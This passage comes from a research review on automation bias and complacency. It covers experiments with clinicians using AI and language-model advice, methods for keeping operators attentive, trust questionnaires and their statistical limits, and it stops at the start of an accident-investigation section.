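| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Every group also rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions. If the rates in the table held throughout the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so the inexperienced group lost more by overruling good advice than they gained by overruling bad advice.

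The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how much worse wrong suggestions were than no advice. The 30% error rate might also have made an attentive radiologist suspicious.

Training had a similar protective effect in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), which tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias among residents with more training were 0.09 times the odds among those with less. For example, if the less trained residents showed the bias in half of their decisions, the more trained residents would show it in about 8%. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller. The residents also didn't interpret any actual images.

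### Experts short of time

If people accept wrong advice to save effort, they should do so more often when they have less time. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested this with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice, and with and without time pressure.

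The advice improved the experts' estimates overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it appeared to make the errors larger, because the experts moved closer to the wrong figure.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about the frequency and severity of automation bias in pathology, and suggests that how the experiment simulated time pressure may explain why the frequency of the bias did not change. It also reports that time pressure clearly worsened the experts' performance when they worked alone, but less so when they had AI advice. The advice could therefore help a laboratory most when it has a backlog, which is also when wrong advice does the most harm.

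The simplest form of the effort explanation predicts more uncritical acceptance when time is short, so it does not easily account for the mixed result. The result fits better with *anchoring*, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has already seen. An expert who sees "60%" may adjust downwards from it and stop too soon, and a deadline would make them stop sooner. On this account, the expert neither accepts the advice outright nor ignores it. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that automation bias did not appear to be the main bias affecting the experts' decisions.

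### Physicians using language models

An early trial found that physicians used too little of the advice from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. One might expect them to accept too much, since these models write fluently about almost any case. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either a language model and the usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

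Physicians would have done much better if they had copied the model's answers, so their problem was disuse, or relying on the model too little. They spent 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 seconds without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both the benefit of automated advice and over-reliance on it. Thirteen family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen subset of these consultations, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

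With the assistant, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The consultations took 10.7% longer.

To measure over-reliance, Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant in the background during unassisted consultations, without showing its suggestions, so they could count how often physicians made the same mistakes on their own. When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, the physician's first diagnosis agreed with them in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones. The comparison suggests that most of the agreement in assisted consultations would have happened without the assistant, because the cases that misled the assistant also misled the physicians.

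The remaining 17 percentage points may be over-reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to tell, since the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of agreement to five times higher odds. The cases were unusually difficult and the unassisted physicians could not look anything up, so the assistant probably seemed more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

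Other trials compare right advice with wrong advice and have no unaided group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), physicians in Pakistan who had trained in AI received recommendations that either were error-free or included some errors, and could decide whether to use them. This design is good for testing whether errors affect people who know that errors occur and are free to ignore the advice. But any difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and separating the two would require an unaided group.

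A simulated diagnostic experiment with 223 health professionals compared correct and incorrect AI support with unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, because the probability of being right can't increase tenfold if it already exceeds 10%.

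Specialists who know they are there to check may catch most errors. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements) in 6.5% of its responses. Their oversight usually identified the hallucinations, and assessments made with the model contained fewer errors overall. This is good evidence that professionals can benefit from advice they know is imperfect. However, the true rate of hallucinations may be higher than 6.5%, because the cardiologists could report only those they noticed.

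### Telling saved effort from deference

Most of these results fit more than one explanation. A person who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and trusted the computer more. An experimenter can test which is true by showing people the contrary evidence, so that they don't have to look for it. People who then stop following wrong advice were probably saving effort, while those who continue are giving the computer too much weight.

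Skitka ran a similar test using three written scenarios, each given to between 61 and 70 students. In one, the student imagined piloting an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Skitka varied the stated accuracy of the computer and the gauges, and asked which engine the student would shut down. The other scenarios concerned a car and a nuclear reactor.

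Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, they mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. She concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look for other information, not because they discount it.

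In the other two scenarios, the students showed a different bias. They preferred to act, whichever source indicated that they should. The average was 0.36 in favour of the computer when only the computer recommended shutting down the reactor, and 0.38 in favour of the gauges when only the gauges indicated a shutdown. In the earlier flight experiments, the aid consistently recommended an action, so some of what looked like deference to automation may have been a preference for action.

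The scenarios are strong evidence that students don't automatically rank a computer above a gauge, but weaker evidence about how people behave in cockpits and hospitals. People are likely to compare two percentages when they see them side by side, but real users rarely know how reliable either source is. Also, nobody in the experiment was busy, tired or in danger.

In the pathology experiment, some experts who had already made a correct estimate changed it when given a wrong figure. They had done most of the work by then, so accepting the figure saved them little. Saved effort can't easily explain the change, unless they had forgotten their first estimate or wanted to avoid examining the image again. The mammogram results are also hard to attribute to a failure to look, because a radiologist has to look at the image to rate it. But working out an independent rating takes further thought,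 and a suggestion makes it easy to stop early.

The effort explanation has more support when the difficulty of checking varies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This deference could still be reasonable, since a person who finds an answer hard to verify would often have found it hard to produce.

A more decisive experiment would vary how long it takes to open the contrary evidence and record who opened it before deciding. It would also show the evidence to some participants chosen at random, because people who choose to open it may already be more suspicious. If the participants who were shown the evidence still followed wrong advice more often than an unaided group made the same mistake, the effort of checking could not fully explain their errors. The existing experiments point to different causes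 in different jobs. Pilots and students with gauges to consult mostly seem not to have looked at them, while image readers, who had everything in view, seem to have let the suggestion influence what they saw. Placing the gauges beside the advice might therefore help pilots, but radiologists already see the image and the suggestion together.

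## Experiments on keeping operators attentive

The operator at the water works could catch more of the controller's failures by dosing by hand all night, but would then have less attention for the reservoirs and the repair crews. A fair test of any measure for keeping operators attentive has to count both the extra failures they catch and the other work they do less well, but many experiments report only the failures.

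### Returning the task to the operator

One remedy is to hand the automated task back to the operator for a while. Researchers use the term *adaptive task allocation* for moving tasks between person and machine during the work. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people track a target and manage fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engine gauges. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard did so. The control groups' gauges stayed automated throughout.

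All the groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups caught significantly more over the next 40 minutes of automation. The findings that Parasuraman and colleagues emphasise are about detection and don't show whether tracking or fuel management suffered.

Later attempts have had less success. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested 54 students over four 25-minute sessions. The students repeatedly returned to manual control for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation. They caught more malfunctions and responded faster while monitoring the gauges themselves, but the gain disappeared once the automation resumed. Jones measured detection, response times and workload, but not performance on the other tasks.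 Another experiment compared two versions of the simulation and two types of screen. Its 60 participants took over monitoring the gauges halfway through, and this had no significant effect either.

Five minutes may be too short to restore a habit of checking, and Jones's conditions had nine students each, so a modest lasting gain could have gone undetected. The 1996 result may also have depended on something particular to that experiment. Its control groups had no interruption of any kind, so a change of routine might have helped as much as the manual work.

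Avril, Cegarra and colleagues recorded where people looked while doing three tasks for 90 minutes. One task was automated, and some participants had planned spells of manual control. Without these spells, people looked less and less at automation that never failed, and more and more at automation that always failed. Planned manual control greatly reduced both trends. The benefit is mixed, because only the first trend might be complacency. People whose automation never works have good reason to watch it more. And when the automation never fails, extra looks take attention from the other tasks without catching anything.

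### What a manual spell takes away

If automation frees 30% of an operator's attention, a schedule like the 1996 one, which takes ten minutes out of 90, leaves about 27% free on average. Jones's schedule of five minutes in every 25 leaves 24%. Any extra monitoring afterwards reduces these figures further.

A spell of manual control causes a second loss, because the operator also makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented detection rates, that 16 malfunctions occur in ten minutes. The automation corrects 14 and the operator catches 40% of the other two, so 1.2 go uncorrected on average. If the operator takes over all 16 and catches 80% of them, 3.2 go uncorrected, which is two more. Over the next 40 minutes the automation misses eight malfunctions, so the operator's detection rate has to rise from 40% to 65% to make up for those two. With less reliable automation, which corrects only nine of the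 16, the manual spell would reduce the number of misses from the start.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured how much worse people do on their other tasks when they resume doing an automated task by hand. Eighteen people alternated between ten-minute blocks of doing three tasks by hand (tracking, gauge monitoring and fuel management) and ten-minute blocks with one of the tasks automated. Six more people had no automation. Tracking improved when either of the other tasks was automated. People also responded faster to the gauges when tracking or fuel management was automated, though the gain in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance. Fuel management performance varied too much between people for any effect to show.

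These gains shrank with practice. By the later blocks, automating the tracking no longer helped people monitor the gauges, so going back to manual tracking would have done little harm to their monitoring. Performance also did not suffer when people resumed a task by hand. However, ten minutes of automation is far too short for manual skill to fade, and with six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss.

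The same report describes a test of how quickly people recover. Another 24 people monitored automated gauges, and in the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. People whose automation had been consistently reliable or consistently poor then began to catch more malfunctions, but they still did worse than people whose automation had alternated between the two levels. An operator who has stopped paying attention may therefore need time on the task to perform as well as one who never stopped. If a period of manual control were too short, it would add work but end before most of the recovery.

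### Switching by brain activity

A fixed schedule interrupts people whether or not their attention has drifted. If a machine could tell when it was drifting, it could hand back work only then. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried this in a NASA-funded project, using electrodes on the scalp. A computer calculated an index of engagement as

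20 × beta / (alpha + theta),

where the letters stand for the strength of the brain's electrical activity in three bands of frequency. Beta is the fastest, and tends to be relatively stronger in people who are alert. The computer updated the index every two seconds and used it to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic, so as to hold engagement steady. Meanwhile participants managed fuel by hand and watched automated gauges for failures.

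Each person whose brain activity controlled the switching had a *yoked* partner, who received the same sequence of switches regardless of their own brain activity. Both partners therefore did the same amount of manual tracking, and any difference between them had to come from whether the switches matched the person's own state.

In a second experiment, without electrodes, participants could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds whenever they wanted. Each again had a partner whose tracking switched at the same times but who had no control over the switching.

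| Average result | Own brain activity | Yoked partner | Own button | Yoked partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel-level error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

People with brain-based switching caught ten percentage points more failures than their partners and did slightly worse at tracking and fuel management. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 18 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in detection is about 17 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a substantial gain. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have set slightly different priorities, which would mean that the brain-based group caught more failures by accepting worse performance on the other tasks.

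The null result shows only that timing the switches by brain activity did not significantly improve performance on the tasks compared with borrowed timing. It does not show that a spell of manual control is useless, because both partners had their tracking switched back and forth and no group worked without the switches. The experiment also switched the tracking task, whereas the 1996 experiment returned the gauges themselves.

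Brain-based timing may have helped some people keep track of the wider situation. A questionnaire had sorted participants by how prone they seemed to complacency, and after each trial they had to recall readings from the surrounding displays. The more prone participants recalled fewer readings than the less prone when the timing was borrowed, but about as many when it was brain-based.

Some earlier experiments had found better results for brain-based switching. But Bailey and colleagues explain that several of these results came from comparisons with a system built to drive engagement to extremes, which might make almost any alternative look good. Another experiment, with 36 people, used yoked partners and did find a benefit, but its tasks were tracking and listening for tones, and did not involve catching automation failures.

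The button had clearer effects, and they were bad. People who could choose when to automate had 43% more fuel-level error than their partners and rated their workload 21% higher, apparently because deciding when to ask for help was an extra task. Most of them hardly used the help, automating the tracking only about 7% of the time. Those who pressed the button more often also tracked worse. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the distraction, but people who were tracking badly also had more reason to press it.

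Prinzel had concluded that people who chose to hand over tracking watched the gauges better. The two results need not conflict, since ten seconds of relief may be too short to make up for the effort of deciding. An operator who could hand over the reservoirs for half an hour would make that decision once instead of 180 times.

### Whether a poor monitor needs more work or less

The 1996 experiment gave people who missed failures more to do, whereas Zhou and Liao (2023) propose giving them more help in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*. Their alarm for construction sites would warn more readily when the person watching seems unable to recognise hazards.

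They object to using workload as the trigger because lower workload often comes with lower situation awareness, as with drivers who use cruise control. They prefer to use performance, and cite a simulation in which an automatic target finder responded to how well people spotted changes on a display. With this target finder, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness than with no target finder or with one that was always on.

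The right remedy depends on why the operator is missing faults. If the water-works operator misses a fault because three crews are calling at once, returning control of the dosing to the operator will make matters worse. More automation may also make matters worse if the operator misses the fault because nothing has happened for hours. A system that reacts only to the number of missed faults can't distinguish the two cases, so it will sometimes apply the wrong remedy.

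Another difficulty is that in a real plant, often nobody knows what the operator has missed. In the laboratory, the experimenter schedules every failure and can score detection at once. Zhou and Liao hope to infer performance from brain activity instead. They recorded the brain activity of 70 construction workers judging 120 photographs as safe or hazardous, and used the recordings to sort the workers into three levels of ability. Sorting people by their reactions to photographs is a step towards such an alarm, but it gives little evidence of whether the alarm would help them catch hazards on a site or how it would affect their other work.

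### Training and accountability

Training could improve monitoring without interrupting the job. In *variable-priority training*, people practise all their tasks together while the instructor changes which one matters most, so they learn to shift attention deliberately. Metzger and colleagues tried this in 2000 as a remedy for complacency and found only a trend towards better monitoring. The trend could be due to chance, and it isn't enough to estimate how much the training helps or how it affects concurrent tasks.

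Letting trainees see the automation fail has stronger support. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees saw wrong diagnoses during practice, while others learned only that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of it. Participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

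This experiment measured checking directly instead of inferring it from errors, which makes it good evidence about complacency. The main result does not show how much other work the extra checking displaced. Training could also lead people to check too much. A trainee who sees two wrong diagnoses in ten cases may expect far more errors than an aid that fails once in 200 cases will make. By the square-root formula, someone who overestimates the failure rate tenfold checks about three times too often.

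Making operators accountable is a way to motivate them to stay attentive. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 181 students on a flight task with an imperfect aid and told some of them they would be held accountable for how they did. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Because the experiment assigned accountability at random, it is better evidence of cause than the earlier finding that pilots who *felt* accountable checked more. The conclusions do not establish whether avoiding these errors made the students worse at tracking.

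In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker may skip checks because the institution bears most of the harm. Accountability addresses this directly by giving the worker more at stake, but its effect depends on what the worker is accountable for. An operator accountable only for the chlorine has a reason to neglect the reservoirs, and an operator accountable for both must still divide their attention between them. Accountability also cannot help someone who is already trying hard and lacks the time.

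### Measures for users of AI tools

Several recent experiments have tested ways to make people who use language models more careful. In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, saw the model's advice, and then answered again. The researchers compared three changes to the advice: adding a warning not to rely on it blindly, highlighting uncertain passages, and leaving the final answer for participants to work out.

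The changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. That can happen when people reject good advice along with bad. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and a warning makes people reject a quarter of its answers indiscriminately, they reject five wrong answers and 20 right ones. The warning would look successful if the experimenter counted only the wrong answers.

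Kim and colleagues, also in 2025, tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources and inconsistencies can make errors easier to find, whereas a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive without adding independent evidence.

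Requiring people to correct the errors they find can make them less attentive. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task, Beck and colleagues required some of them to correct any error they flagged. These people engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, because flagging an error created extra work. Requiring reviewers to justify every rejection could have the same effect. Requiring them to justify every acceptance would instead discourage acceptance, but reviewers would also have to spend time justifying every correct suggestion they accepted.

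None of these three experiments gave people other work while they used the AI, so they do not show how much of the freed capacity the measures use up. Bo and colleagues' design could not have shown this, because everybody had to solve each question before seeing the advice.

Managers could also plant known mistakes in AI-written code before review, much as airport security systems already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Bahner and colleagues' result gives the idea some indirect support, since it shows that encountering errors can make people check more. Planted errors would also help measure how much a person misses, a measure that performance-based task allocation lacks outside the laboratory. The measure is rough, since a reviewer who catches six of ten planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

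Planted errors also take time to review. If they greatly outnumber real errors, they will train people to check more often than the real errors justify. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, especially if they are cruder than the errors the tool makes.

### Sending checks where they matter most

Measures that raise the overall level of monitoring help only when an operator checks too little. Past the optimal rate, the benefit of each further check doesn't justify the attention it takes, and if the operator monitors everything, there is no longer any reason to delegate.

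The solution is to make each check more likely to find an error. Suppose, as before, that a dosing program is wrong in five cases out of 100 and that a proper check takes ten minutes. Suppose also that the program marks 20 of its recommendations as uncertain, including four of the five errors.

| Recommendations checked | Time spent | Wrong doses found | Minutes for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
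| All 100 | 1,000 min | 5 | 200 |
| 20 at random | 200 min | 1 | 200 |
| The 20 marked uncertain | 200 min | 4 | 50 |
| The other 80 | 800 min | 1 | 800 |

By checking only the uncertain cases, the operator finds 80% of the errors and keeps 80% of the time.

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display of this kind with pilots using an aid that diagnosed icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its continually updated confidence level. Those who saw the updates had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Earlier work on icing had found that wrong advice caused stalls on most approaches, so a cue that identified doubtful advice could prevent a great deal of harm. But stalls measure performance only on the aided task, not how much attention the display took from the rest of flying.

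Alarms can work in the same way by showing how likely a problem is. Ordinary alarms for rare hazards give many false warnings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports that well over half of the warnings may be false in some systems that predict conflicts between aircraft. A graded alarm lets operators deal with a probable fault at once and leave a possible one until they finish what they are doing.

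In one experiment, people tracked a target while judging whether a set of four numbers indicated a signal. An alarm conveyed the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. This is closer to what delegation needs than most of the other measures, because it can improve detection without worsening performance on the concurrent task.

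Likelihood alone is a poor guide to what to check when some failures do far more harm than others. In the table, checking an uncertain case has a one in five chance of finding an error, and checking a confident case has a one in 80 chance. If every check takes equally long, a confident case deserves priority only if an error there would do more than 16 times as much harm as an error in an uncertain case. A dose that could poison a town may meet that test, and so may an AI agent's request to delete a database, even if the agent has made the same kind of request correctly a hundred times.

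Targeting also depends on whether the program assigns low confidence to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. A program that reads a fouled sensor may give a wrong recommendation with high confidence, and an operator who checks only the uncertain cases would miss it. The operator could guard against this by also checking ten of the 80 high-confidence recommendations at random, which would take another 100 minutes. If one of the 80 is wrong, each batch of ten has a one in eight chance of including it, so finding it would take eight batches on average.

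## Questionnaires on trust and willingness to monitor

The water company could recruit people inclined to keep checking, instead of changing how its operators work. It might ask applicants how they feel about handing tasks to machines and turn down the most enthusiastic. That would make sense only if the people who favour delegation are also the ones who stop checking. Researchers can test this by asking the same people about both delegation and checking.

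### The 1993 scale

For 25 years, most research on this question used a questionnaire called the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. In *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) distinguished complacent behaviour, such as missing a failure, from *complacency potential*, a set of attitudes that may lead to such behaviour. They thought these attitudes might do so only in combination with other conditions, such as heavy workload, fatigue or inexperience, so an operator could have high complacency potential for years without missing anything.

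The questionnaire began as 100 statements about automation, from which four readers familiar with aviation incident reports picked 20. Only 16 of these counted towards the score. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so scores could range from 16 to 80. The 139 students who completed the questionnaire averaged about 58. When 44 of them filled it in again three months later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87, so the scale measured something fairly stable.

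The statements mostly concerned everyday technology of the time, such as cash machines, video recorders and library catalogues. Hardly any were about checking machines. The closest one described passing a police speed trap and worrying that the car's cruise control might not be working properly. The scale therefore mainly measured whether people had a good opinion of machines.

In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh and colleagues (1993) compared these scores with behaviour. Twenty-four non-pilots did the usual flight simulation with automated gauges. Among those with high scores on the scale, people with more complacent attitudes tended to catch a smaller share of the automation failures (a correlation of −0.42).

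The researchers called the relationship modest, and it is also very uncertain. If half of the participants counted as high scorers, the correlation is based on 12 people, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.2. The researchers reported it only for the high scorers, and a pattern in one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one that holds for everybody.

The scale also works less well than it did in 1993. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people the 12 statements listed in the 1993 paper. Singh and colleagues had sorted these into four groups (confidence, reliance, trust and safety), but the new answers did not fit those groups or a single overall scale. The change was large in the safety group, which had only two statements, one about cash machines and one about video recorders. The 1993 consistency figure implies a correlation of about 0.9 between people's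 answers to the two, and the 2019 figure implies about 0.2.

Merritt and colleagues suggest that the cause may be outdated technology, the small original sample, or the four scored statements they could not obtain. The missing statements are the least likely cause. The 12 published statements make up all four groups, so the missing ones must belong to a fifth group, on general attitudes to automation, which Singh and colleagues had kept separate from complacency.

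### Approving of delegation and being unwilling to check

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements. None named a particular technology, and many described being busy, because nearly everyone would claim to monitor a machine if they had nothing else to do. The researchers paid 500 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 50 cents each to complete the questionnaires. They discarded the responses of 25 people whose answers looked careless or highly unusual.

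Merritt and colleagues used half of the sample to find statements that the same people tended to agree with, then confirmed the grouping in the other half. The statements fell into two groups of five. People who score highly on the first, *alleviating workload*, approve of delegation, agreeing for example that it makes sense to delegate a task to automation when they have a lot to do. The second, *monitoring*, includes the statement that carefully watching automation takes time away from more important or interesting things.

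The two scores correlated at only 0.14. Merritt and colleagues estimated that the correlation would be 0.21 if both scales measured without error. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 implies that about 54% of the people who approve of delegation more than average would also be more reluctant than average to check, compared with 50% if the two attitudes were unrelated. The water company would therefore gain very little by turning down the more enthusiastic half of its applicants.

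Respondents agreed (4.02 out of 5 on average) that if automation can help with something, it makes sense to pay more attention to their other tasks, which describes the delegation of attention almost exactly. They agreed just as strongly (4.01) that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance even if it can help them. Most people evidently see no conflict between moving attention to other work and still checking the automation. They agreed less strongly (3.25) that they were likely to watch automation carefully for errors even when they had a lot to do, which suggests that some people expect to check less than they think they should.

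The low correlation may be misleading because nearly everyone in the sample approved of delegation, and a scale on which people hardly differ cannot correlate strongly with anything. The two attitudes might be more closely linked in a group with more varied opinions, such as a workforce where some people resent the new controller.

### What people said they would do

Merritt and colleagues also asked how often respondents would monitor automation in five risky situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, if they were very busy. The table shows how the answers correlated with the new scales and several older ones.

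| Scale | Correlation with the new "monitoring" scale | Correlation with how often people said they would monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of delegation ("alleviating workload") | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Unwillingness to check ("monitoring") | – | −0.38 |
| 1993 complacency-potential scale | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| General tendency to trust machines | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Expectation that automation performs perfectly | 0.26 | −0.25 |
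| Preference for multitasking | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Approval of delegation and the 1993 scale barely predicted how much people said they would monitor. Unwillingness to check was the best predictor. The older scales together, including one on all-or-nothing thinking about automation, accounted for about 6% of the variation in the answers. Adding the two new scales raised this to 16%, almost entirely because of the "monitoring" scale.

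Merritt and colleagues describe the direction of this result inconsistently. In one passage, people with high scores on the "monitoring" scale are less complacent, while in another they are less inclined to monitor. The second description is right, because three of the five statements are against checking and the researchers reversed the scores of the two that favour it. A high score therefore means unwillingness to check, despite the scale's name. The outcome's name, "hypothetical complacency", is also misleading, because its ratings ran from 1 for "never" monitoring to 5 for "constantly", so a high score means *less* complacency. The negative correlation therefore means that people who dislike checking said they would check less.

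The abstract also reports a regression weight, −0.42, as the correlation. Among people with the same scores on the 1993 scale and on approval of delegation, those who scored one point higher on unwillingness to check rated their own monitoring 0.42 points lower on the five-point scale. The raw correlation is −0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. By coincidence, the 1993 research also found a correlation of −0.42, but with failures that people actually caught or missed.

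### Limits of the new scale

Part of the −0.38 may arise only because people describe themselves consistently. One statement on the "monitoring" scale is about being likely to watch automation carefully when busy, and the outcome questions are about how often the respondent would monitor automation when busy. Similar answers to such similar questions do not show that either answer is true.

Merritt and colleagues did not measure how much people actually monitor automation, and they acknowledge that people may monitor more when the danger is real. Their respondents mostly knew automation from low-stakes products such as in-car navigation, so pilots or plant operators might answer differently. They recommend testing the scale against eye movements or the time people take to notice a failure.

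Even if the scale predicted monitoring perfectly, it would not identify misuse. One of its statements is that "constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". Under the checking model, constant monitoring is a waste of time even for the controller that fails once an hour. An applicant who agrees with the statement might neglect the display, or might understand the trade-off better than one who disagrees.

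Adding up all ten answers can also hide the scale's main finding. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for human factors in cybersecurity, lists the scale as a single ten-item questionnaire on attitudes to using and monitoring automation, but Merritt and colleagues recommend treating the two halves as separate scales. Someone who strongly approves of delegation but is very willing to check (five ratings of 5 and five of 1) gets the same total, 30, as someone who is neutral about everything. According to *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023), researchers also frequently misuse other psychological inventories, which are popular for modelling how people deal with AI.

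### Stated trust and actual monitoring

Researchers have more often asked people how much they trust a particular machine and then compared the answers with their behavior. They usually predict that people who trust the machine more will check it less. Bagheri and Jamieson found no such link in 2004. Bailey and Scerbo later found a link, but only when they pooled their data.

Pooling people who used more and less reliable automation can produce a correlation between trust and monitoring even if trust has no effect. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, trust rose and monitoring worsened as the automation became more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with reliable automation rate their trust at 4 out of 5 on average and catch 40% of its failures, while an equal number with unreliable automation rate it at 2 and catch 70%. Suppose also that trust and detection are uncorrelated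 within each group, with standard deviations of 0.7 for trust ratings and 20 percentage points for detection rates. The correlation across both groups would still be about −0.5.

The pooled correlation could reflect a real effect of trust, since reliable automation might raise people's trust and so lead them to monitor less. But people might also look less often because looking rarely reveals anything, while their trust rises at the same time. *Effects of Automation Reliability and Trust on System Monitoring Performance in Simulated Flight Tasks* (2018) better supports the second explanation. People in that experiment monitored less well when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, but their trust appeared to have little impact.

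Trust and monitoring can even fall together. In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (Karpinsky et al., 2018), participants tracked a target by hand while monitoring a system with the help of unreliable warnings. When the tracking was harder, they trusted the automation less and looked less at the task it was helping with, although the usual prediction is that people monitor more when they trust less.

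*Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) describes one interpretation of this result, in which workload reduced trust and the lower trust then reduced attention. That is possible, because people may stop attending to an aid they consider useless. A simpler explanation is that hard tracking keeps people's eyes on the target whatever they think of the aid. Karpinsky and colleagues varied tracking difficulty, not trust itself, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

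The effect of workload on trust also depends on the situation. Sato and colleagues found that trust rose under high workload when the scenario involved risk, as the title of their paper indicates. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust Towards Imperfect Automation* (Sato, 2020) varied both workload and task priority, and its results suggested that priorities can remove the harmful effect of workload on trust. A trust rating from a quiet shift may therefore be a poor guide to the same operator's trust during an emergency, let alone to how often they will look at the display.

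Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed cases where people's behaviour did not match their reported trust. Some people reported high trust in automation but still chose to work by hand, while others reported low trust but relied on poor automation anyway, particularly when they were busy. Someone who trusts the controller may still dose by hand because they trust their own skill more.

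Drnec and colleagues concluded that a person's level of trust does not predict how they will interact with a machine, and that researchers should focus on observable behaviour and the decisions behind it. Ten years later, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) wrote that it was still unclear how closely self-reported trust matches people's actual use of automation. The water company would probably learn more about its applicants by having them handle the dosing, reservoirs and radio calls in a simulator and recording how often they looked at the chlorine display. But an hour in a simulator would not show how often they would look after three months without a failure.

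## Accident investigations

Accident investigators often study people who have relied on the same automation for years, which experimenters can rarely do. Investigators can sometimes also show which check would have revealed the fault.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

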